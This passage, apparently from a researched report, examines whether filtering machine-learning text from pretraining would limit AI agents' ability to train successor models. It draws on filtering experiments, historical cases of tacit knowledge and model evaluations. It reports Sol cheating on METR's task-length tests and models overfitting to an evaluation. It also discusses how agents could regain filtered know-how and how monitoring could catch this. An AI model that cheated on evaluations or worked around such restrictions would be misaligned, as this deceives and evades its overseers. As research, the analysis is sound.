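- **Text labelled as unwanted** passes through the whole network, but training changes only the reserved parameters.
- **Text labelled as harmless** passes through the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
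- **Unlabelled text** trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

The advantage over filtering comes from how the method handles unlabelled text. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, an unlabelled passage on the unwanted subject mostly changes those same parameters. This was tested on small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. After the reserved parameters were zeroed, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from just under a million tokens. The proportion that leaked through fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

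They also tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Localization removed more biology than deleting the biology articles did. It also removed more than deleting the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well, while preserving more of those neighbouring subjects. It made training about 5% or 6% less efficient. The models are tiny, and the researchers call the results a proof of concept.

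*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a later version with a separate module for each of several subjects. A developer can switch each module on or off when the model runs, so a laboratory could in principle keep a machine-learning module for its own researchers and leave it out of the public model.

### How much training restores the missing subject

Anyone with a copy of the parameters can try to teach the model the excluded subject by training it further. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology papers they had tried to exclude. The models improved but remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered model, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the non-profit group that led the work. A safeguard the team had added after pretraining failed much sooner, and even training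 on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it.

Three hundred million tokens is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering did more damage in larger models here too. Further training on the missing proteins undid the damage for at most about $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters.

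Filtering can also look more or less durable depending on the measure. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of a web corpus and then trained the resulting models on medical papers. Their billion-parameter model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The unfiltered model had no special training on journal articles either, so the filtered model probably caught up partly by learning their style. Recovering performance on a quiz about particular facts would be harder.

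In a stronger treatment, Glarou and Jaggi also adjusted the model at regular intervals during pretraining to make it worse at predicting some of the documents they had filtered out. For a model with a billion parameters, the attacker then needed about 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone.

Machine-learning knowledge would be easier to restore than biology knowledge in one respect, because machine-learning papers are free to download. O'Brien and colleagues expect a lack of good data to limit an attacker more than a lack of compute, and note that creating the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000. If a developer released a model trained without machine-learning papers, a user with modest skills and a small budget could probably supply much of what was missing. Restriction makes more sense for a model whose parameters stay inside a laboratory.

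Low-cost restoration of filtered material can also help a developer who follows Millidge's plan and adds machine-learning research only after checking the model for safety. Rathi and Radford think the cost would be reasonable. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model may use knowledge less well if it gets it this late, so Millidge's research assistant might turn out somewhat worse than one trained on the papers from the start.

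### Experiments closest to filtering machine-learning text

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes machine-learning research from a training corpus and then measures how well the resulting model can train another model.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used a word list to remove general discussion of AI systems, along with unflattering mentions of intelligent machines such as the computer HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data but left basic knowledge about AI in place. The researchers gave the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter model scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. In the main set of scenarios, it chose the misaligned option 31% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model.

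This lends some support to Millidge's case for such a filter. But Tice and colleagues got a much larger improvement by leaving the corpus unfiltered and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which brought the rate down to 9%. They didn't test whether the filtered model was worse at machine learning.

A few groups have trained models only on old books and newspapers. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several whose training text ends between 1875 and 1930, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Text that old contains no machine learning, computer code or modern statistics, so if such a model failed at training AI systems, nobody could tell which absence was responsible. The paper doesn't test that ability; it compares how well the models predict text from before and after their cut-off dates.

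A direct experiment would need two models that differ only in whether they were trained on machine-learning text. Researchers could give each model the same small training job twice, once with papers to consult and once without.

### Facts and skills

Until someone runs that experiment, the biology and medicine results are the best guide, and they mostly measure facts or the ability to predict text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge from a small share of the documents. They think it works much less well on broad tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which don't require precise knowledge.

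Some training know-how consists of precise facts. For example, QK-Norm can stabilize an unstable training run. This appears in a limited number of papers and code repositories, and a model that had never read them probably wouldn't know it.

Filtering out machine learning documents would not stop a model from learning how to find the cause of a fault. Hugging Face used a controlled comparison to trace a fault in SmolLM3 to a shared random seed. Programmers isolate ordinary bugs in the same way, and they discuss it in many documents that have nothing to do with neural networks, so the filter would leave those documents in the corpus. But the model might not learn that two halves of a split model need different seeds.

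Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds text about medicine, whereas an ideal filter would remove whatever text makes a model better at medicine. These two sets of text seem to have matched fairly well in their experiments. The match would probably be worse for machine learning, because a calculus course or a guide to reading noisy measurements also makes a model better at training models.

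The protein experiments offer a rough hint about which abilities survive filtering. Maiwald and colleagues asked their models to predict the effects of mutations, which takes more than recalling a written fact. In the two largest models, filtering out viral proteins harmed predictions of a viral protein's biological fitness more than predictions of its stability. The researchers think the models may have learned more about stability from other proteins. A language model trained without machine-learning text might similarly keep the training skills that resemble other engineering but lose those specific to neural networks. But predicting the effects of mutations is very different from training a model, and most of the measured effect came from one family of viruses.

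### The overlap with code, statistics and optimization

Even medicine is not clearly separate from neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter removed the most medical fifth of the corpus. Before any further training, the filtered models' performance had dropped about a quarter to a third as much on biology questions as on medical ones, and had hardly changed on other general subjects. Token filtering is more precise, but Rathi and Radford still found a slight decline in biology.

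Machine learning overlaps with neighbouring fields more than medicine does. Some text belongs both to machine learning and to another subject, and context can't settle how to classify it. A fast routine for multiplying matrices on a GPU is useful for weather simulation and for training language models. Statistics courses teach gradient descent, the basic method behind the algorithms that train neural networks, because statisticians use it too. Shared vocabulary is a small part of the problem. Words such as "kernel", "batch" and "loss" have other meanings in operating systems, manufacturing and accounting, but a good token classifier can use the surrounding text to tell which meaning applies.

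A developer could remove only papers, tutorials and code about training large models. The model would probably lose little general ability. It would still know optimization, statistics and GPU programming, which it would need to work out some of the missing methods.

A wider filter would also remove numerical code and much of statistics, making the model worse at programming and data analysis, which are among the main things customers pay for. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia test shows a milder form of this trade-off. Deleting medicine, chemistry and environmental articles along with biology made the model worse at biology than deleting biology articles alone, but also made it worse at those other subjects.

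In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the entanglement that Anthropic described is an open question for filtering too. The paper's example is cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The paper also asks whether a model could develop unsafe abilities from data that a filter has approved. Both questions apply to machine learning, which seems at least as hard a case.

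Localization might handle mixed text better, because a developer can leave doubtful passages unlabelled and still train on them. But the method relies on the model using different parameters for the unwanted subject than for everything else. If a model uses the same parameters for training code as for other GPU programming, deleting them to remove the first ability would also damage the second.

### What a filtered model can still look up

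Filtering affects only what a model learns in training. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 questions they wrote based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for someone who had the abstract. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstracts were in the prompt.

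The safeguard that the team added after pretraining did help here. It disrupts the model's processing of the unwanted subject, so the model fails even when its input contains the answer. But none of the combinations the team tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstracts.

An agent with web access could download the papers its developer had filtered out of its training text. O'Brien and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that a person who can connect a model to a search engine could also search without it, so the model adds little. That reasoning suits biological weapons, where the worry is what a person might do with the model's help, but not machine learning, where the worry is that an agent will do the research itself.

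Looking things up may still work less well for training problems than it did in this test. The abstracts contained the answers, whereas an agent whose training run is failing would have to suspect the right kind of fault, find a relevant paper and adapt its remedy. A model with no background in the subject could go wrong at any of these steps. Even with the answers supplied, the filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. EleutherAI suggests that the best performance may draw on both what a model remembers and the text it is given.

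Filtering also doesn't affect records that someone gives the model, such as the configuration Sol adapted for Luna, or lessons that an agent saves from its own experiments. To keep a model ignorant of machine learning, a developer would have to control its web access, files and notes as well as its training text.

Rathi and Radford point out that filtering can help even if it doesn't leave a model completely ignorant of a subject. A capable model that hasn't absorbed the subject may have to reason through it at length before it can act, which gives monitoring software more to detect. An agent that already knows a training method can apply it in a few lines of code, while one that has to look the method up or work it out will probably leave a much longer record, provided that the developer keeps the reasoning in readable text and someone checks it.

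## What people could do with text but without practice

Much of the support for the belief that unwritten practice matters more than text comes from studies of people, especially those who tried to build a laser or a nuclear weapon from documents without having practised the work. Corpus restriction would put a model in roughly the opposite position, since it removes text but doesn't stop an agent from practising. These cases are therefore better evidence on whether text is enough than on how much harder the work becomes without text.

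### Laboratories that tried to copy a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser that had been secret for two years. Collins, in *The TEA Set* (1974), studied how British laboratories learned to build one. He found seven that had built one or were still trying, and interviewed their staff. He later interviewed people at the North American laboratories that had supplied the know-how. The laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

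Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several people had tried. Where a laboratory succeeded, its staff had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or somebody had moved between the two. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins traced involved a longer stay, such as a student placement or a visiting fellowship. The informant also had to have built the laser personally. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed.

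Contact with a successful laboratory wasn't always enough either. Builders often failed after a first visit and had to go back or telephone. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, couldn't explain why, and gave up.

The papers lacked several kinds of know-how, some of which their authors left out deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always includes enough to show that its authors have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Hosts also withheld details from visitors, though more politely. They answered questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could leave without the important detail.

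Other details were missing because nobody knew that they mattered. One developer had four conflicting theories of how the more advanced version worked. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised that another group's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer, a part that people then thought insignificant. He noticed this only because of his previous experience.

The laboratory that had designed the electrodes supplied equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly by hand and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thinks that cooperation between the British laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

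Very little of this is tacit in the narrow sense of being impossible to write down. One sentence about how rough the electrodes could be would have solved the machining problem, and the hosts who kept quiet could have shared what they knew. Collins argues that all knowledge depends partly on rules that may be impossible to state. He may be right, but most of his examples are things people wouldn't say or didn't yet know. The study is much stronger evidence that published papers leave out necessary know-how than that such know-how can't be written down.

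Collins also says this case probably suits his argument unusually well, because the field was so new that scientists hadn't picked up the relevant skills in their training. He doesn't claim that building the laser from publications is impossible. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version, which suggests to him that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without reading about it. By the time he wrote, one article had given scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university was trying to build a laser from it, and had begun by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

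The same difficulty can last much longer than it did with the laser. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a Russian measurement of a property of sapphire that Western scientists took twenty years to repeat, partly because they lacked the tacit knowledge.

### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. Building them again would be closer to inventing them than to copying them.

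The fuller version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a chapter written with Spinardi, defines explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy impersonally. Tacit knowledge is what they haven't put into that form, and perhaps can't. This definition covers all unwritten practice, including what an engineer could explain if asked. Skills decay if nobody uses them, whereas widely copied documents survive almost anything short of a social catastrophe.

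One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's three bodies of evidence is the wartime project at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Its founders thought that most of the difficulty lay in producing the nuclear material. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join because the laboratory's task would be too easy. The first plans provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of them working on practical engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. This shows that knowing the physics wasn't enough, though MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that some of what was missing may have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering.

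They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but said these only approximated a real explosion. They considered a prediction fairly good if the measured result came within 25% of it. Designers therefore also relied on judgement, which they learned by working beside senior colleagues and seeing how tests turned out. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and one interviewee counted only about fifty good designers in the country. Another had tried to write a secret textbook of the craft and given up.

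These people had a motive to stress judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which would make judgement harder to acquire. But the minority who favoured a ban also accepted that tacit knowledge mattered, as did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

The third body of evidence is how long other countries took.

| Country | Start of development | First test | What its designers had from an earlier programme |
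|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed diagram and description, but no people |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Over twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual written from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known help with the design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Shredded but legible papers left by Soviet advisers |

The Soviet case is the closest to having text without practice. A spy had supplied the description, and the leader of the project later said that it hardly reduced the experimental work. His team still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. But the description, together with an official American history published in 1945, did save effort by giving the team enough confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. Without those documents, the team would presumably have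 spent more of its resources on approaches that led nowhere, and corpus restriction could have this kind of effect on an agent.

Britain fits the theory less well. Its team had personal experience of a successful project, which is what the laser builders needed, but still took a year longer than the Soviet team. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this partly to a lack of resources and partly to other parts of the British state being slow to release skilled staff. Those explanations are reasonable, but they also show that the dates are weak evidence about tacit knowledge. Every country in the table had to produce the nuclear material as well as design the weapon, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken.

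The first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this as evidence against a strong form of their view. The early failures came at Livermore, a second American laboratory, whose cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written but didn't always find it easy to work with the people there. These failures are ambiguous evidence for the view, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying.

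Iraq later acquired the open literature, relevant computer programs and much of the specialised equipment, but it was short of skilled people and hadn't built a nuclear weapon by 1991. The shortage wasn't the only cause, because an Israeli air raid had ended Iraq's first plan for obtaining nuclear material.

MacKenzie and Spinardi think that a break of about two generations might be long enough for the tacit knowledge to disappear. They give three reasons for not expecting too much from its loss:

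- People would still know that the task was possible, which encourages effort and tells them where to direct it.
- They could learn some of the skills elsewhere, for example in the nuclear power industry.
- A simpler route to a crude weapon might exist, even though every known programme took an elaborate one.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly treats the gradual loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last, alongside dismantling materials and institutions and creating new forms of governance.

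People who lose a skill may not notice that they have lost it. Older nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that staff came to trust their computer programs more during a voluntary three-year halt to testing that began in 1958. One said of the programs that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". An engineer who has read every published account of training but has never watched a run fail could become overconfident in the same way.

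### Three physicists and the open literature

The main historical evidence on the other side is the Nth Country Experiment, which Livermore ran from 1964 to 1967. The name refers to whichever country acquired nuclear weapons next. The laboratory hired two physicists with recent doctorates, and later a third, and asked them for a credible weapon design based only on unclassified sources.

According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American records, the physicists finished a design after about three person-years of work. They had chosen the harder of the two known approaches, partly because it was more interesting. The design apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to make the parts, and the physicists considered it credible without a test.

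The physicists ran no explosive test, but Livermore gave them computing time and unclassified technical support, which few outsiders could expect. They could consult the committee overseeing them only in writing, because its members worried that a raised eyebrow might give something away. That precaution is a sign of how much know-how can pass between people without being written down. The physicists also had a large literature published since 1945 and, unlike the wartime scientists, knew from the start that a bomb would work.

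The three physicists were also not typical. They ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and the laboratory had selected them for their ability to do independent research. The laboratory's James Frank, who edited the final report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it.

It is uncertain whether their design would have worked. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, notes that censors removed almost everything in the report that could settle the question. In the surviving fragments, two reviewers say that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and that confidence in the expected result seemed unwarranted. The favourable evidence Wellerstein found was one participant's recollection, decades later, that Frank had told them it would have made an impressive bang.

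Records that the National Security Archive has since published are more favourable. A 1967 State Department notice calls the design workable, and Frank told officials that the experiment had succeeded, though he could have meant only that the physicists had produced a design experts took seriously. The physicists probably got a good deal right, but nobody outside the government can tell how much.

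To turn a correct design into a working device, somebody still has to obtain the nuclear material, make every part accurately and assemble the parts safely. Wellerstein stresses that the three physicists did none of this. Their report assumed a production complex and several hundred staff, whose skills the experiment never tested. Wellerstein also argues that confidence in the weapon is the hardest thing for a newcomer to obtain. American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had calibrated their equations against thousands of tests, and reading can't replace that testing.

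The experiment therefore conflicts less with MacKenzie and Spinardi than it first appears to. Capable people with good literature and a computer can make substantial progress on a paper design. The evidence for tacit knowledge mostly concerns building the design and judging whether it will work.

Beginners may get much less from text than three carefully selected physicists did. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory work, some with language models and the others with the internet alone. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people against five, which is far too few to show whether the models helped. The estimate of their effect on each individual task also had a wide interval. Nearly everybody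 failed the core task despite having plenty to read, which fits the view that instructions give novices only limited help with manual work. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and a current model might give better advice.

### How model training differs from physical crafts

The British group with the failed laser could never be sure that its copy was exact, but anyone who has a laboratory's code and configuration files can copy them perfectly. The copy includes settings that, like the laser's transformer, nobody realised were important. This is partly why Sol could adapt OpenAI's configuration for Luna. A published paper rarely includes that much detail, and even a complete recipe can fail on a larger model or a different cluster of machines.

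Experiments are also much easier to run in AI training. The laser builders who thought their electrodes had to be precise would have had to make a rough pair to test that belief. A team that doesn't know how precisely to set a learning rate can train several small models and compare them. The software records the loss at every step, and the team can repeat a trial with one thing changed. Hugging Face ran more than a hundred such trials for SmolLM3. Weapons designers needed years to develop judgement partly because they had so few tests to learn from. An agent with enough GPUs could complete a comparable number of small training runs in weeks.

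Cheap experiments aren't enough, though. The laser was also cheap, yet people with well-equipped laboratories couldn't build it from the papers. A laser that doesn't work gives few clues about why, and one scientist told Collins that laboratories' big lasers worked perhaps one day in five. A training log gives far more information, but some faults, such as the shared random seed in SmolLM3, don't show up in it.

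The laser builders could also telephone somebody, which was easier than continuing to experiment, so Collins's study can't show how long they would have taken alone. The Soviet bomb project is better evidence because its team had documents but nobody to ask, and it rebuilt the practice in four years with enormous resources. If agents are similar, a lack of unwritten practice would delay them but not stop them, and the length of the delay would depend mainly on how many experiments they could run and how quickly.

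Full-size training runs are more like nuclear tests. Both are scarce and expensive, so people rely on predictions from cheaper work. Weapons designers adjusted their computer programs to match past explosions, and training teams extrapolate from small models. Either prediction can fail in a range where nobody has experience. But a training run is much easier to learn from. A nuclear explosion destroys nearby instruments almost at once, and designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that several conflicting explanations could fit the same result. A training team can watch a run for weeks, return to a saved copy and try something else, as Marin did when it added QK-Norm partway through.

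The amount of practice a task requires also depends on how ambitious the design is. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that judgement mattered most for weapons close to the limits of performance, where small changes could cause failure, and that its role in basic designs was more open to dispute. Model training probably follows the same pattern, because the public record is much more complete for small models than for the largest runs.

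The historical argument is therefore weaker if an agent only has to train or modify a modest model, because it can practise with little computing power and the published recipes are good. The argument is stronger if the dangerous step is building a successor at the largest scale, because the agent would need either the records of a team that had already done such a run or enough computing power to learn from its own mistakes at that scale.

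## What current models can do in real training work

If models already lack the most dangerous practical know-how, they should do badly at work that depends on a laboratory's private records and its engineers' experience. Most of the public evidence on this comes from OpenAI, which tests its models on real research bugs and small training jobs before release.

### Bugs from OpenAI's own experiments

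OpenAI tests whether its models can find and fix 41 real bugs from its internal research experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for what was then OpenAI's most capable broadly released model, reports that Astra scored 78.05%, which is what solving 32 of the 41 bugs would give.

It is harder to say how much progress this represents, because OpenAI published a curve across reasoning effort levels instead of a single score for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship in July. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as meaningfully better at these bugs than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and OpenAI later used similar words for Astra's improvement over Sol. However, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to Astra's card later in September, scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna.

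Astra's score is evidence against the claim that models lack practical know-how altogether. OpenAI credits the model with searching large codebases and inspecting experiments, so it didn't work from memory. It evidently had access to the relevant private records, as Sol did when it adapted Luna's configuration. But the records didn't contain a diagnosis, and diagnosing faults is a large part of what engineers are supposed to learn from experience.

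The test may still make the work look easier than it is. When a task is to fix a bug, the model is presumably told that something is wrong, whereas Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on a trillion tokens before suspecting the code that splits the model across GPUs. Six of OpenAI's tasks come closer to that situation, because the model has to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments from real experiments without any hint about what to look for. The overall score doesn't show how many of these six Astra solved. The collection also can't include bugs that nobody at OpenAI noticed.

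With only 41 bugs, each one changes the score by 2.4 percentage points. Treating them as a random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 88%. Astra might also have seen some of the fixes during training if OpenAI trains its models on internal code and messages, which its public descriptions neither confirm nor rule out.

OpenAI puts the score below its indicative threshold for High capability, the level beneath Critical in its framework for tracking dangerous abilities. It expects debugging to improve earlier than other research skills, because many debugging tasks require searching through a lot of information but not building anything new. Success at debugging is therefore weak evidence that a model could plan a research programme.

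A flawed test can make models look less skilled than they are. OpenAI dropped an earlier test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, after a review found that some of its problems couldn't be solved under the test conditions. Failing such a problem isn't evidence that a model lacks practical knowledge, because an experienced engineer would also fail if, for example, the solution were in a file that the test didn't provide.

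OpenAI also tests models on its own hardware, which public text presumably describes in little detail. The agent receives reference materials, a development environment and a set of tests. It must write a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, that is correct and faster than a baseline. OpenAI says that Astra performs strongly, which is better than Redko and colleagues' experiment with a rare programming language would suggest. Newer models may be better at working from unfamiliar documents. If so, a laboratory could make up for a gap in the training text by giving the model a good manual.

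### Laboratory practice that nobody had published

OpenAI's biology tests measure knowledge of unpublished practice more directly than its machine-learning tests do. For one biology test, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used in the lab themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps. They then introduced a realistic mistake, described the failed result, and asked what had gone wrong. The test has 156 questions about 52 procedures. A separate test, ProtocolQA, has 108 questions about errors inserted into commonly published procedures.

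| Test | A strong expert (80th percentile) | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra fell short of a strong expert on the published procedures but beat one on the unpublished ones. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna show the same pattern. If models knew only what people had written down, they should compare best with experts on the published procedures.

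The two tests used different questions and different experts (19 for the published procedures and 12 for the unpublished ones), so the reversal may be partly due to a difference in difficulty. But the score on unpublished procedures is by itself evidence that a model can answer many questions about practice that was never in its corpus, probably because the corpus described thousands of related procedures and the model can reason from them.

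So even if unwritten practice never enters the corpus, as premise 3 states, a model may still learn it. If models infer such practice from related written material, filtering out that material would achieve more than the first conclusion allows.

These answers fit in a few sentences, so the test covers practice that people can state rather than tacit knowledge in the narrow sense. Answering a question is also easier than doing the work. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial could consult language models and still mostly failed at the lab work. The gap between advice and action should be smaller for a model doing training work, because that work consists of editing files and running commands.

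### How an agent learns by experiment

An agent can also learn by experiment what it can't get from its corpus or by reasoning. Given a training script, it proposes a change, such as a higher learning rate. It runs the script, reads the loss and the time taken, and decides whether to keep the change before proposing another. What it learns stays in its context and is lost when the session ends, unless the agent or its developer saves it.

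Reinforcement learning can make the lesson permanent, because it adjusts the model's parameters so that the choices made in better attempts become more likely. Suppose four attempts at the same job score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4, so a typical method would make the choices in the best attempt more likely, make those in the worst less likely, and leave those in the other two about as likely as before. Nobody has to know why the best attempt worked. After enough jobs, the model might have a sense, which neither it nor its developer could put into words, of which change to try first.

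That would be tacit knowledge in the narrow sense. In its description, OpenAI says that reinforcement learning teaches its models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, but it doesn't say whether the practice tasks include training other models.

Astra's cybersecurity tests show that an agent can discover facts that no text contains. OpenAI's experts gave it the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find a way in, under rules that forbade them to contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that used previously unknown flaws, which filtering its training text could not have kept from it. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack.

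Model training gives slower and less certain feedback than an attack that either works or doesn't. Compute also limits how much a model can practise. One of OpenAI's small post-training jobs uses a single GPU for up to five hours, while SmolLM3's main run used enough GPU time for about 55,000 of those jobs. A laboratory can easily let a model practise on small jobs thousands of times, but no laboratory can do that with full-size runs. Any skill a model gains through reinforcement learning will therefore come mainly from small jobs, and its value at larger scale will depend on how well small results carry over.

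### Training a small model faster

OpenAI's NanoGPT test gives an agent one H100, a GPU widely used for training, and a script that trains a small language model. The agent has to reach a target loss in less time. If the original script takes time t₀ and the agent's version takes t, the score is

(t₀ − t) / t₀

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A version that takes half as long scores 0.5, and a score of 1 would mean training a model in no time at all. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means that it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. Gains get harder to make as the score rises. To get from there to 80%, an agent would have to cut the remaining time by more than a quarter.

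GPT-5.6 Sol improved substantially on GPT-5.5 in this test, and Astra improved on Sol. These gains are evidence that models can tune a training run, but they don't show where the ability comes from. In the PDF version of the July card, OpenAI links the human score to a November 2024 log in a public code repository that records fast training runs. A model trained on recent public code could have read that solution and others like it. Astra may have beaten Sol because it runs better experiments or because it remembers more published tricks.

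OpenAI cautions that both results come from a small training setup, and that success in it doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and operate a frontier pretraining run or reduce its risks in advance. An agent could understand the NanoGPT script perfectly without encountering SmolLM3's shared random seed, overfilled storage or slow index, because none of these problems would arise in a short run on one GPU.

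### Designing a post-training recipe

PostTrainBench Lite requires more judgement. The agent gets a base model (one that has been pretrained but not post-trained), one H100, internet access, a store of datasets and five hours. It has to raise the model's score on a particular test, such as a mathematics competition or a set of programming problems. It chooses the data, training method and run configuration, and decides what to do next after seeing the first results. The benchmark pairs each of three base models with each of four tests, for 12 combinations.

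OpenAI scores the result by how much of a gap the agent closes:

(S_trial − S_base) / (S_instruct − S_base)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S_base | The score of the model the agent started with |
| S_trial | The score of the model the agent submitted |
| S_instruct | The score of a reference version that has already been trained to follow instructions |

Suppose the base model gets 20% on the test and the reference version gets 70%. An agent that raises the base model to 55% has closed 35 points of a 50-point gap and scores 0.7. Matching or beating the reference version scores 1. The agent has an easier target than the reference model's developers presumably had, because the agent needs to do well on only one test, while the developers wanted a model for general use.

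In July, OpenAI reported that Sol and Terra, the mid-sized model in the same family, were better than GPT-5.5 at selecting data and carrying out experiments in the time available. But they often relied on a narrow set of strategies, and couldn't yet reliably design and carry out a full recipe across different models and goals. With more reasoning effort, they sometimes fitted their work too closely to the evaluation, which OpenAI calls a poor research decision that also hurt performance. This looks like a failure to recognize when to stop trusting a measure, which engineers learn from experience. OpenAI charts Astra's results on the same test but doesn't discuss them, so it's unclear from the text whether these weaknesses remain.

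One of the three base models is SmolLM3, and Hugging Face, which made it, has published an account of its post-training. The agent can look up that account and may have been trained on it. Its performance with SmolLM3 could therefore depend heavily on public text, although the five-hour limit would stop it from simply repeating what Hugging Face did.

The suite also includes 72 competition-style machine-learning problems, some from 2025 and 2026. An agent may submit up to three answers and see how each one scores on the hidden test data. OpenAI ranks the agent's answers against solutions generated with additional computing power rather than against human entries, so the ranking is useful for comparing models but doesn't show how they compare with engineers.

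### Rebuilding a model from its paper

The closest modern counterparts to Collins's laser builders are the AI agents in ReproBAIT, a test run by the biological-risk non-profit SecureBio. The agents have to reproduce biological AI models from published papers on their own. Across six tasks, a version of Astra without its usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69%.

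Unlike the laser builders, these agents came fairly close to the published results without contacting the authors. Cheaper experiments probably helped, and published papers on AI models may also leave out less than the laser papers did. Six tasks are too few to say much more, and a single percentage could hide complete success on some papers and failure on others. The missing 17% could be due to details the papers omitted, or just to a shortage of time and computing power.

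The improvement from Sol to Astra is perhaps more interesting than either score. If both models had the same papers to work from, the same know-how was missing for both, but Astra got more out of the papers. How much practical know-how a reader needs to add depends on the reader as well as the paper. As models improve, published text could become more useful to them, and withholding it would then matter more.

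### Where agents still fail

Open-ended research is a harder test than reproducing a known result, because nobody can tell the agent what score to aim for. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two case studies in which agents did the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the agents' papers. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest, as Collins and Thorne would expect, that agents can now do the parts of research that have a clear test, such as making the code run, more reliably than the parts that depend on a field's standards.

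METR (2026), an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete without help, judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It tried to measure the length of software tasks, in human working time, that Sol completes with a 50% success rate, but the result depended almost entirely on how it treated Sol's attempts to cheat.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
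|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
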